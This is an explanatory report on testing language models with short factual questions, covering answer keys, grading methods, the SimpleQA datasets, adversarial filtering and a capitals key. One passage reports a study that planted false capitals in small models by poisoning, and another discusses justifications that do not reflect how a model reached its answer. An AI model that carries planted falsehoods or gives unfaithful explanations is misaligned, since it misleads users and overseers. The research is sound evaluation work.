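# Testing language models on short factual questions: answer keys, grading, and whether a model's reasons match what it recalls

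## What a short factual question can measure

A short factual question, also called a factoid question, has one brief answer that anyone can check, such as a name, a date or a place. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of 52 question-answering datasets, gives "What is the capital of California?" as a typical example. People have been building systems to answer questions since the 1960s. This report covers language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on an enormous amount of text enables a model to state many facts, and asking it short factual questions is the easiest way to find out which ones.

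### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a tester sends a model the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", perhaps with an instruction to keep the answer short, and the model responds, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The tester has already stored Canberra as the gold answer, the one that counts as correct for grading. The answer key contains the gold answers for all the questions, plus accepted variants and rules for special cases. For a question about the capital of Ukraine, for example, the key would list Kiev as an alias (another accepted name) for Kyiv.

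The oldest grading method still in wide use is exact match, which converts the response and the gold answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives a score of 1 if the two are then identical and 0 otherwise. The response above gets 0, although nobody would call it wrong. Token F1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1, gives it one third because only one of its five remaining words appears in the gold answer.

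Newer tests use a model grader in large part because responses can be full sentences. A model grader, also called an "autorater" or "LLM judge", is a second language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the response and assigns a grade. The grader in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses three grades. A response is correct if it contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it, so the Canberra sentence is correct. "Sydney" is incorrect. "I don't know" is an abstention, which the grader marks "not attempted".

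A single grade is weak evidence about a model, so testers combine the grades from many questions. If a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its accuracy is 70%. Its accuracy when attempted, which leaves out the declined questions, is 70 out of 90, or about 78%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, about 74%. Token F1 is also a harmonic mean, but it measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those in the answer key.

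### Recall and search

All of this assumes that the model could not look anything up. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this arrangement "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students have to memorise the material. They took existing question sets, removed the accompanying documents, and trained a model called T5 to answer from the question alone. Any right answer then had to be recalled, meaning produced from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their largest models, with around 11 billion parameters, outscored most of the rival systems, nearly all of which searched for documents first.

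When a model can search the web, the Australia question tests whether it decides to search, picks a decent page, and copies the right word from it. These skills are useful and may matter most to someone choosing a product, but a correct answer no longer shows that the model knew the fact. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models without tools on a set of deliberately hard questions, and the best model got about 55% right. With tools, performance was nearly perfect. The question writers had to link a web page supporting each answer, so the answers could be found online. OpenAI, which published the original SimpleQA questions, also compared its own models with browsing off (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024).

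*NanoKnow* (2026) studied small models whose training text is open to inspection. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers gave a model a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from text the model had already trained on. So a model can fail to recall a fact in a closed-book test even when the fact is in its training data. The relative gain was smaller for bigger models, which fits the paper's finding that they recall more unaided.

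### Four questions about one response

Someone who reads "Canberra" on a screen might want to know any of four things:

- Is the answer correct?
- Does the model know the fact reliably?
- If the model gave a justification, meaning reasons for its answer, are those reasons true?
- Did those reasons lead the model to the answer?

Ordinary grading measures only whether an answer is correct, and its accuracy depends on the answer key. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that exact match had marked wrong and judged only 93 to be real errors. Most of the rest were rephrasings or correct answers missing from the key, and some were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them.

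Measuring reliability takes more than one response to the same question. Wei and colleagues put the same question to a model 100 times and found that the more often its most common answer came up, the more likely that answer was to be right. If a model replies "Canberra" 60 times and "Sydney" 40 times, a tester who asks once will probably record a correct answer and miss the inconsistency. The form of the request, meaning its wording or layout, also matters. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared 16 models on 600 queries and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model can give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it directly but fail to give it in a longer piece about his life.

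Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a similar gap during training. They tracked facts such as France–Paris through six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. Once a model got a fact right in one format and could handle a second format in general, they expected it to get the fact right in the second format too. In 47.9% of the cases they could test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it did not do so when expected. Facts that a model first got right by writing out the answer generally carried over to the other formats, while facts it first got right by picking or judging an answer often did not. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will answer an open question.

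A correct answer does not show that the model's reasons are true. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a reply from a small model, DS-Qwen-1.5B, to a question about the capital of Greece. The model names Athens, then adds that Athens is the capital of the Peloponnese and of "the island of Greece". Athens is not the capital of the Peloponnese, and Greece is not an island. A grader following the instructions that Haas and colleagues wrote would still mark the reply correct, because it would ignore extra material that does not contradict the gold answer. That rule is sensible for a test of recall, but it lets a model get full marks for a reply that contains false statements.

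A tester can check such claims against an atlas or ask the same model about each one separately. A justification is factually consistent if it agrees with those separate answers. Consistent claims can still be false, since a model may give the same wrong information both times. But if a justification states that Greece is an island and the model answers "no" when asked whether it is, the stated reason conflicts with the model's own recall.

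Finally, a model's reasons can be true and consistent with everything else it says, yet play no part in producing its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification reflects what led the model to its answer. The Greek example suggests why this is hard to judge. When DS-Qwen-1.5B's reply opened with "Okay" instead of "The", the model reasoned at length, remarked that Athens was the much larger city, and answered Thessaloniki. Writing out the reasoning seems to have changed the answer, but we can't tell from one pair of transcripts which sentence changed it.

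*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports a cleaner case, in which researchers planted false capitals in small models and then asked which currency a country's capital uses. Four questions met their strict entry conditions. On all four, the model gave the true currency when it had to answer at once, but when it had to name the capital first, it named the false city and gave that city's currency. Across all 231 questions, without the entry conditions, the model answered with the false city's currency or continent 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it didn't. Four questions is a small sample, but the mechanism is simple. A model can go straight from country to currency without using the capital. If it then cited the capital to explain its answer, the explanation might sound plausible but describe steps the model never took.

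### From TREC to SimpleQA Verified

In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering track to TREC, its Text Retrieval Conference. NIST's *Overview* describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering without a fixed subject area. The first set of questions, listed in *TREC-8 Questions*, includes six about capitals, Uruguay's and Sri Lanka's among them. Systems had to find their answers in a fixed collection of documents, and NIST dropped two of the 200 questions from the scoring because the collection contained no answer to them, according to its *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002). The best systems answered more than two thirds of the questions. Human assessors graded the answers, and Voorhees and Tice (2000) reported that the assessors had legitimate differences of opinion even about answers this short.

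Unlike later tests, the TREC question answering track continued to separate systems, because its organisers kept making it harder. They added questions that required lists as answers, then series of linked questions, then blogs alongside the news articles. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2007) reports that the best system answered 70.6% of the factoid questions correctly and the runner-up 49.4%, a gap wide enough to separate them clearly. But an answer earned credit only if a document in the collection supported it, so the track measured how well systems found and read information rather than what they remembered.

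TriviaQA and Natural Questions also began as reading tests. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) complained that the best models often came close to human performance on a new dataset within months or a year. They responded with about 95,000 questions that trivia enthusiasts had written with no particular document in view. A strong system at the time scored 68% on SQuAD, an older reading test, and 40% on TriviaQA, where people scored roughly 80%. Two years later, in *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues used queries that people had typed into Google, and annotators marked the answers on Wikipedia pages. The release has 307,373 training examples. It added questions from people who wanted to know the answers, rather than replacing a test that had become too easy. Roberts and colleagues then turned both sets into tests of recall by leaving the documents out. In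 2020, the best score they listed for the single-answer version of Natural Questions, with or without search, was 41.5, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Wei and colleagues described both sets as saturated by 2024, meaning that strong models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. At such high scores, small faults in the answer key start to matter. If three gold answers in a hundred are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97, and a model that scores 98 may only have made the same mistakes as the key. SimpleQA left more room for improvement with 4,326 questions, each of which its writers kept only if at least one of several OpenAI models had answered it incorrectly. All eight models in the first comparison got fewer than half of them right. SimpleQA also grades abstentions separately from wrong answers, which distinguishes a model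 that admits ignorance from one that invents an answer.

SimpleQA Verified followed a year later for a different reason. Haas and colleagues thought its predecessor's scores were unreliable, though models still had room to improve on it. Some gold answers were wrong, and many questions were near-copies of one another. For example, 119 asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that happened to know those dates could gain several points. The cleaned set has 1,000 questions.

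### Why capitals are still useful

Questions about national capitals are of little use for ranking strong models, which get nearly all of them right. The popularity of the subjects explains much of this. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) sorts the subjects of its questions by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them, on the grounds that models know popular facts far better than rare ones. Countries are among the most popular subjects, while SimpleQA's questions cover facts that few web pages mention.

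An easy fact makes a good control. If a tester rewords an obscure question and the model gets it wrong, the rewording may have caused the error, or the model may have only guessed correctly before. Lucky guessing is much less likely with a question as easy as the capital of Australia, so a failure points to whatever the tester changed. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) uses easy questions in this way. Its 100 questions, including that one, stay fixed while the researchers alter the model's own output to test whether it detects the change.

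Capitals also work well in multi-step questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The answer is Montgomery and the intermediate step has to be Alabama, so anyone examining the model's internals knows what to look for. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses 367 capitals of countries, states and provinces, and asks for the last letter of the capital's name. Its list leaves out places that share most of their name with their capital, which is a sensible precaution because a model could guess Guatemala City from the question.

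Invented countries give the tightest control over what a model has been taught. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both copies could complete that sentence almost without fail. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, one copy produced the capital 97.7% of the time and the other never did. The copies differed only in their earlier training, in which the successful one had seen other capitals in five request forms and the unsuccessful one had seen them only as statements. A tester who used only the list layout would have concluded that the unsuccessful copy had learned no capitals. The model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the gap may well be smaller in a large chat model that has seen real capitals in many phrasings.

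## Writing questions that have one checkable answer

A tester can copy questions about capitals from an atlas, but someone has to write harder questions. Many of the questions that first come to mind are useless for testing because they have more than one right answer. For example, "When did Canberra become the capital of Australia?" could be answered with 1908, when Australia chose the district, 1913, when it named the city, or 1927, when it moved its Parliament there. "In what year did the Australian Parliament first sit in Canberra?" has only one answer, 1927.

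SimpleQA needed thousands of questions like that. Its designers hired people, whom they call AI trainers, to write them, and published the rules the trainers followed.

### Fixing the scope

Wei and colleagues required each question to specify the kind of answer expected. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, trainers had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

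The answer also had to stay the same over time. For example, a question could ask who Meredith's partner was in Season 13 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but not who her partner is, since that may change with each new season. Trainers weren't allowed to fix the date by adding "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that the test would be fair to any model whose training data ran at least that far.

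These rules are harder to follow than they sound, because a writer who has one answer in mind has little reason to look for another. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language counterpart to SimpleQA, gives "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" as a question to reject. Zhu Qizhen was a Ming emperor who took the throne in 1435, lost it, and took it again in 1457, so the question has two correct answers even though it asks for a year. Even "What is the capital of South Africa?" has more than one correct answer, since the country has three capitals.

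*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) finds a similar fault in Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches. One question was what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The key accepts 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. Quiz competition writers have rules for preventing this kind of ambiguity, and the US Department of Transportation bans ambiguous questions from its exams for flight instructors.

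### Checking each answer

A SimpleQA trainer wrote a question and linked a page that supported the answer. ChatGPT then checked whether the question was missing units, had an answer that might change, or had more than one answer, and the trainer revised whatever it flagged. After that, a second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer.

Hiding the first trainer's answer from the second matters because someone asked to confirm "1927" will probably search for Canberra and 1927 together and find a page that supports it. With only the question, they may answer 1913, which shows that the question is badly worded. The second trainer also had to say whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same.

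Wei et al. dropped a question if the two answers disagreed, if the second trainer said no on either point, or if all the pages the two trainers found came from one website. This must have removed some good questions, since the second trainer could have made a mistake, but replacing a good question is easier than finding a bad one later. He et al. instead had a third annotator settle disagreements, which saves more questions but relies on one person's judgement. They then compared the human answers with a language model's and kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

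Requiring two websites gives less protection than it seems to, because websites copy from each other. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), a report on a contest between question-answering systems, describes disputes in which English Wikipedia supported the wrong answer.

### From 56 mismatches to a 3% error rate

To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from the finished set and had a third trainer answer them. They used a ChatGPT grader to compare the new answers with the key, and 94.4% matched. They then read all 56 that did not.

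| What they found | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answers that the grader counted as mismatches | 56 |
| The grader was wrong, and the answer did match | 15 |
| The third trainer answered incompletely, such as giving a year when the question asked for month and year | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
| The question or its gold answer was at fault | 28 |

Subtracting 15, 7 and 6 from the 56 mismatches leaves 28 real faults in 1,000 questions, or 2.8%, which Wei and colleagues round to 3%. The other half of the mismatches had nothing to do with the answer key. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but Wikipedia and the History channel's website give different dates. A third asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown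 at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015.

An estimate from a sample should come with a margin of error. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests models on British public health guidance, reports that 5.5% of 800 randomly chosen questions were ambiguous or invalid on manual review, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 7.3%. The same formula applied to SimpleQA, where 28 of 1,000 sampled questions were faulty, gives an interval of about 1.9% to 4.0%, or roughly 80 to 175 faulty questions in the full set.

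That range accounts only for sampling error. The audit could catch a fault only when the third trainer's answer differed from the key, so a question passed if all three trainers had read the same mistaken page. The estimate also assumes that the ChatGPT grader never accepted an answer that didn't match. Shared mistakes or wrongly accepted answers would make the true rate higher, so it seems safer to treat 3% as a low estimate.

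### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified by going through SimpleQA again themselves. They published the number of questions at every stage.

| Questions removed at each stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 |
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too close in meaning to another question | 224 | 2,871 |
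| Too close in wording to another question | 207 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts use by AI companies | 809 | 1,855 |
| Over-represented topic or type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous or conflicting sources, answer not a number | 101 | 1,117 |
| Conflicting sources, answer a number | 44 | 1,073 |
| None (accepted ranges added to numerical answers) | 0 | 1,073 |
| All the filter models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

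Haas and colleagues discarded 3,326 questions, half of them because they overlapped with others. They found questions with similar meanings by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They found questions with similar wording by comparing the words directly, giving rare words more weight. Before the cut, the set included 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven about episodes of *South Park*. Among the Colombian questions, they kept the one on Tipacoque and removed those on Motavita and Turbo.

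Haas and colleagues suspect that SimpleQA's trainers had the wrong incentives. They couldn't check this, because OpenAI's release doesn't show who wrote which question, but the suspicion is plausible. The trainers had to write questions that models got wrong. A trainer who discovered that models don't know when one small Colombian town was founded could meet that requirement again by asking the same question about other towns.

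Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions to respect limits that the source websites' publishers had placed on what AI companies may do with their pages, not because the questions were flawed. The publishers had set these limits in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to automated visitors.

Only the two stages that dealt with conflicting sources removed questions for having wrong or doubtful answers. Together they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers and kept those questions, so the share with some fault was higher than 12%.

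SimpleQA as a whole is probably not that bad, however. The two teams counted different things. Haas and colleagues removed numerical questions whose sources differed from the gold answer by more than 5%, even if the gold answer was correct. Their 1,218 questions were also far from a random sample, because when they chose which overlapping questions to keep, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

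Selecting hard questions also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose that 30 keys in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and that a model answers 80% of the other 970 questions correctly. It fails 194 of those 970 and probably all 30 with wrong keys. If a tester keeps only the 224 questions the model failed, the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%.

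The last round of manual checks turned up smaller problems. One source link led to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. Some answer keys gave a full date when the question asked only for the month and year, and others weren't specific enough.

### Borrowing questions from quizzes

Joshi and colleagues avoided most of this labour when they built TriviaQA by collecting questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites instead of writing their own. They threw out questions with fewer than four words as too simple or too vague. Then they searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing each answer and dropped the questions for which they found none, which reduced the set from 110,495 questions to 95,956. They didn't have someone answer every question without seeing the existing answer, as SimpleQA later did with a second trainer. A person did check about 2,300 cases, mainly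 to see whether the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

Joshi and colleagues accepted all the aliases that Wikipedia lists for an answer, so nobody had to think of them. In a sample of 200 answers, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. When the answer was a number or a free phrase, the key held only the version from the quiz site.

This method produces a very large key with little effort, but someone needs to read through the result to check it. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on scoring systems that report their confidence, describes a manual review of several hundred TriviaQA questions. Some keys contained nonsense or offensive messages. A typing error had made one question meaningless ("Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney first supplied the voice?"). Other questions were out of date, such as one about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final.

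Joshi and colleagues read 100 responses that their grading had marked wrong and found three with an incorrect gold answer and three that were valid but missing from the key. The system they were testing got about 60% of questions wrong, so each kind of fault affected roughly 2% of all questions, though three cases give only a very rough estimate. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, checked 2,000 TriviaQA questions by hand and removed 62 (3.1%) because the answer could change or the key was badly damaged. They removed 590 of 3,610 questions (16.3%) from Natural Questions for the same reasons. One of those had a single opening bracket as its stored answer to a question about the season in which a character dies in *Gossip Girl*.

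Wang and colleagues left ordinary factual errors in place, so neither figure is a full error rate, and the similarity between TriviaQA's 3.1% and SimpleQA's 3% is a coincidence. The gap between the two older sets is more informative. Quiz writers usually fix a question's scope because they know contestants will argue, while people typing into a search engine have no reason to. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* cites an earlier finding that around half of Natural Questions' questions are ambiguous in some way.

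Faults of this kind can carry over into later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors from older tests of mathematics and general knowledge into newer tests built from them, whose makers had assumed the old answer keys were correct. A new test that reuses TriviaQA's questions will probably include some of its errors too.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

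SimpleQA's most debatable rule is that at least one OpenAI model had to get each question wrong. The trainers who wrote the questions saw responses from four models as they worked, and for most of the project all four were versions of GPT-4. Near the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed somewhat easier questions and made the test more useful for small models. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the rule more loosely, saying that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had to answer most questions falsely.

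A rule like this delays saturation. It also saves work, since a question that every model answers correctly takes as much effort to run as one that separates them. In the example comparison in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, 2,500 questions are enough if every question helps to separate the systems, but the tester needs 15,000 if three quarters of them are too easy, too hard or faulty.

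The most obvious drawback of removing questions that models answer correctly is that scores go down by design. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they revised their question set. It rose from 54.0 to 58.4 while they were removing questions with conflicting sources and adding ranges to numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 when they dropped 73 questions that all three of their filter models had answered correctly.

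He et al. filtered out many more questions. They began with 10,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as Wikipedia, and discarded every one that four strong models all answered correctly. About 6,310 remained, and further checks cut these to about 3,000. GPT-4o, one of the four models, scored 59.3% on the final set, but it had answered all of the roughly 3,690 discarded questions correctly. If the later checks removed easy and hard questions in equal proportion, its score on the original 10,000 would have been about 74%.

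So a score on a filtered test, such as GPT-4o's 38% on SimpleQA, doesn't estimate how often a model is right in everyday use. The unfiltered score of 74% wouldn't either, because chatbot users don't draw their questions evenly from an encyclopaedia.

Filtering can also be unfair to the models used to filter the questions. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with no correlation between which questions they get right. If a tester keeps only the 40 questions that the first model fails, that model scores zero, while the second, which is equally good, still scores about 60%. The effect is smaller in practice because models tend to get the same questions right, and because SimpleQA required only one wrong response out of four to keep a question.

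Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used one model at a time to filter out the easy examples from four language tasks, then tested 18 models on what was left. Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly all of them, but their ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering. A model that shared its initial training with the filter usually dropped several places and never rose. Human annotators also agreed least on the remaining examples, which fits the arithmetic about bad answer keys.

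These models were small by today's standards, and the tasks were ones such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the effect may not be the same size for trivia. Phang and colleagues also looked at a test whose writers had tried to fool a particular model as they wrote, which is closer to how SimpleQA's trainers worked. The targeted model scored well below chance, while most of the others scored about at chance.

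Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested four Claude models, made by Anthropic, which had played no part in the filtering. If the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Claude should have found them easy. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9% right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that SimpleQA doesn't merely collect the blind spots of one company's models. It doesn't show how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score, because nobody ran both models on the questions that the trainers threw away. The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%.

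Haas and colleagues defend their last filter by saying that cleaning had made the test easier, and that they wanted to leave developers as much room for improvement as before. Average scores across 13 models are almost the same on the old and new sets. But GPT-4o, one of the three filter models, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three drops were statistically significant. They look like the penalty that Phang and colleagues described, although the new set also has a different mix of topics, and the Gemini 2.5 models' scores hardly changed even though an older Gemini was the third filter model.

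Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the models used to filter it, and recommend trying a wide range of other models. Wrong keys, which filtering can concentrate in a test, are also fairly easy to look for, because good models will often agree on the same "wrong" answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tried this on multiple-choice cybersecurity tests, flagging each question on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A model with search then checked 998 flagged questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Agreement among models is therefore a reason to recheck the key, but not to change it. It would also help if test-makers saved the questions their filters reject, so that they could report each model's score with and without them.

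## Building an answer key for national capitals

The question "What is the capital of X?" works for every country, so most of the work in testing national capitals is building the answer key. Most countries take a few seconds each, but for perhaps twenty the tester has to decide what counts as a capital, on what date and under what name. Suppose a tester is building a key for 195 countries, dated 1 December 2026.

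### Choosing the countries

The United Nations has 193 members and two observer states, the Holy See (Vatican City) and Palestine, which makes 195. The United States also recognised 195 countries in 2021, according to Geography Realm's *How Many Countries Are There?*, but its list had Kosovo instead of Palestine. Such lists also change over time, and the British government added the State of Palestine to its own in 2025 (Permanent Committee on Geographical Names, *Timeline of country name changes in HMG use*). The key should therefore name the list it uses and the list's date.

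Longer lists include territories. The standard list of country codes has 249 entries, including Greenland, whose capital is Nuuk, and Antarctica, which has no capital. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) used a list of this length to test five AI systems that can search the web before answering. They wanted facts that a good model should know without searching. They took the answers from Google's Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind its search results, and settled ambiguous cases, such as countries with several administrative capitals, by hand.

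Four of the five systems got every capital right. One of them, GPT-4o with an optional search tool, did so without searching. Google's AI Overviews made the only error, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia.

The question partly caused that error, because the template didn't specify whether Georgia meant the country or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. A careful writer would ask about "the country of Georgia", and would give the full names of the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The tester might also leave out Singapore, Djibouti and San Marino, whose names, like Guatemala's, reveal the answer.

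### Finding a source that lasts

*The World Factbook*, a reference work from the US Central Intelligence Agency, used to be an obvious source. It covered 258 countries, territories and similar areas, according to Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook*. The CIA announced the Factbook's end on 4 February 2026 in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, pointed out that the agency had also removed the archived editions and redirected every page to the announcement. Links in old answer keys no longer reach the Factbook's entries, so a tester should save a dated copy of whatever source they use.

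Copies of the Factbook survive elsewhere, but they go out of date. One list of capitals on the website of IIASA, a research institute in Austria, still gives Rangoon as the capital of Burma, although the government moved to Naypyidaw in 2005. The list is more useful for countries with more than one capital. For Bolivia it gives both La Paz, the seat of government, and Sucre, the legal capital and seat of the judiciary, so a tester can see that there is a choice to make.

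Google's Knowledge Graph is more current, but it can change without notice, so someone who repeats the test a year later may grade against different answers. A Wikipedia list avoids this problem if the tester links to a particular revision, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages. Hard cases are worth checking against the country's constitution or laws.

### Rules for the hard cases

South Africa divides the functions of a capital among three cities. The president and ministries work in Pretoria, Parliament meets in Cape Town, and the Supreme Court of Appeal sits in Bloemfontein. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the president and the legislature are in La Paz. The Dutch constitution names Amsterdam, while the government, parliament and supreme court are all in The Hague.

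A tester who uses the capital named in the constitution would list Sucre for Bolivia and Amsterdam for the Netherlands, while one who uses the seat of government would list La Paz and The Hague. Neither rule settles South Africa, because its constitution doesn't name a capital and "seat of government" could mean either Pretoria or Cape Town.

Switzerland's constitution doesn't name a capital. The government and parliament are in Bern, which the Swiss call the "federal city". Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, has no official capital, and its government offices are in the district of Yaren. The seat of government is a sensible fallback for both countries, as it is for the United Kingdom, whose capital is London by convention. But "Nauru has no official capital" is a better answer than "Yaren", so the key should accept both.

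Jerusalem raises a different problem because Israeli law names it as the capital, but most countries don't recognise it as such, as Geography Fieldwork notes in *World Capital Cities*. The United States has recognised it as the capital since December 2017. Palestinian leaders also claim Jerusalem as their capital, and run their administration from Ramallah. If a test asks for the capital of Israel, the grade will partly reflect a political position, whichever gold answer the tester stores. Asking "In which city does Israel's parliament sit?" avoids this, since nobody disputes that it sits in Jerusalem.

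Countries also move their capitals. Burundi's parliament voted in 2019 to move the capital from Bujumbura to Gitega. Indonesia passed a law in 2022 to replace Jakarta with a new city, Nusantara, but Jakarta remains the capital until the president issues a decree, so the tester needs to check for that decree when finalising the key. A workable rule is to count a move from the day it takes legal effect, even if the government announced it years earlier and moving its offices takes years.

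That rule is harder to apply to Equatorial Guinea. On 2 January 2026 President Teodoro Obiang moved the capital by decree from Malabo, on an island, to Ciudad de la Paz, a planned city on the mainland, as ArchDaily reported in *Equatorial Guinea Relocates Its Capital From Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz*. The decree gave the presidency, government agencies and public enterprises a year to move, according to Africanews' *Equatorial Guinea* (2026). In September, Radio Macuto's *Ciudad de la Paz, capital de papel y funcionarios en Bata* (2026) reported that officials were still living in Bata, the largest mainland city, because the new capital lacked housing and services. The World Bank's country overview, *Equatorial Guinea*, calls Malabo the capital in one sentence and says in the next that Ciudad de la Paz became the official capital in 2026 and that ministries still work in Malabo and Bata.

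Under the legal rule, the gold answer for Equatorial Guinea is Ciudad de la Paz. But a model whose training text ends in 2025 could only have learned Malabo, which was correct at the time, and marking it wrong would measure the age of its training data. (A model grader with equally old training data might make the same mistake.) Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in SimpleQA by requiring answers that don't change. A capitals key can't do that for every country, but it can record when each answer took effect and accept the earlier answer from models whose training text ends before that date.

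A new name for the same city is easier to handle. Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, became Nur-Sultan in 2019 and Astana again in 2022. "Nur-Sultan" still refers to the right city, so the key should list it as an alias. Bujumbura is not an alias for Gitega, because they are different cities.

Spelling variants are aliases too. The key needs both Kiev and Kyiv, and both Yaounde and Yaoundé, since some matching software treats an accented letter as a different letter. *Toponymic factfiles* (2020, last updated September 2026), a set of papers on place names by country from the Permanent Committee on Geographical Names, could also help with spellings.

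The answer key should list aliases separately for each country. In November 2026 the government of Equatorial Guinea shortened the name of its new capital, Ciudad de la Paz, to "La Paz" in *Reunión de alto nivel para revisar la Agenda 2035*. If a tester used one list of interchangeable names for the whole test, "Ciudad de la Paz" would be accepted as an answer for Bolivia.

### Drop, accept or reword

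These decisions affect only a few countries, but they can change the score noticeably. Suppose a model gives the following eight answers:

| Country | Model's answer | Why a strict tester might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | Cotonou | Porto-Novo is the official capital |
| Bolivia | La Paz | The constitution names Sucre |
| Equatorial Guinea | Malabo | The 2026 decree names Ciudad de la Paz |
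| Eswatini | Lobamba | Mbabane is the administrative capital |
| Israel | Jerusalem | Most countries don't recognise it |
| Nauru | No official capital | Reference works list Yaren |
| South Africa | Cape Town | The ministries are in Pretoria |
| Sri Lanka | Colombo | Parliament sits in Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte |

Each of the 195 countries is worth about 0.51 percentage points. If the model gets the other 187 right, a tester who accepts all eight answers gives it 100%, and one who rejects them gives the same answers 95.9%, a difference of 4.1 points. On a list of 249, the difference would be 3.2 points. Since Kirsten and colleagues found almost no errors, a gap of this size could easily decide which of two models scores higher.

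The tester can drop the doubtful questions, accept several answers, or reword the questions. Suppose the same model also misses two ordinary capitals. With a strict key, it scores 185 out of 195, or 94.9%. Accepting several answers raises that to 193 out of 195, or 99.0%. Dropping the eight questions gives nearly the same score, 185 out of 187, or 98.9%.

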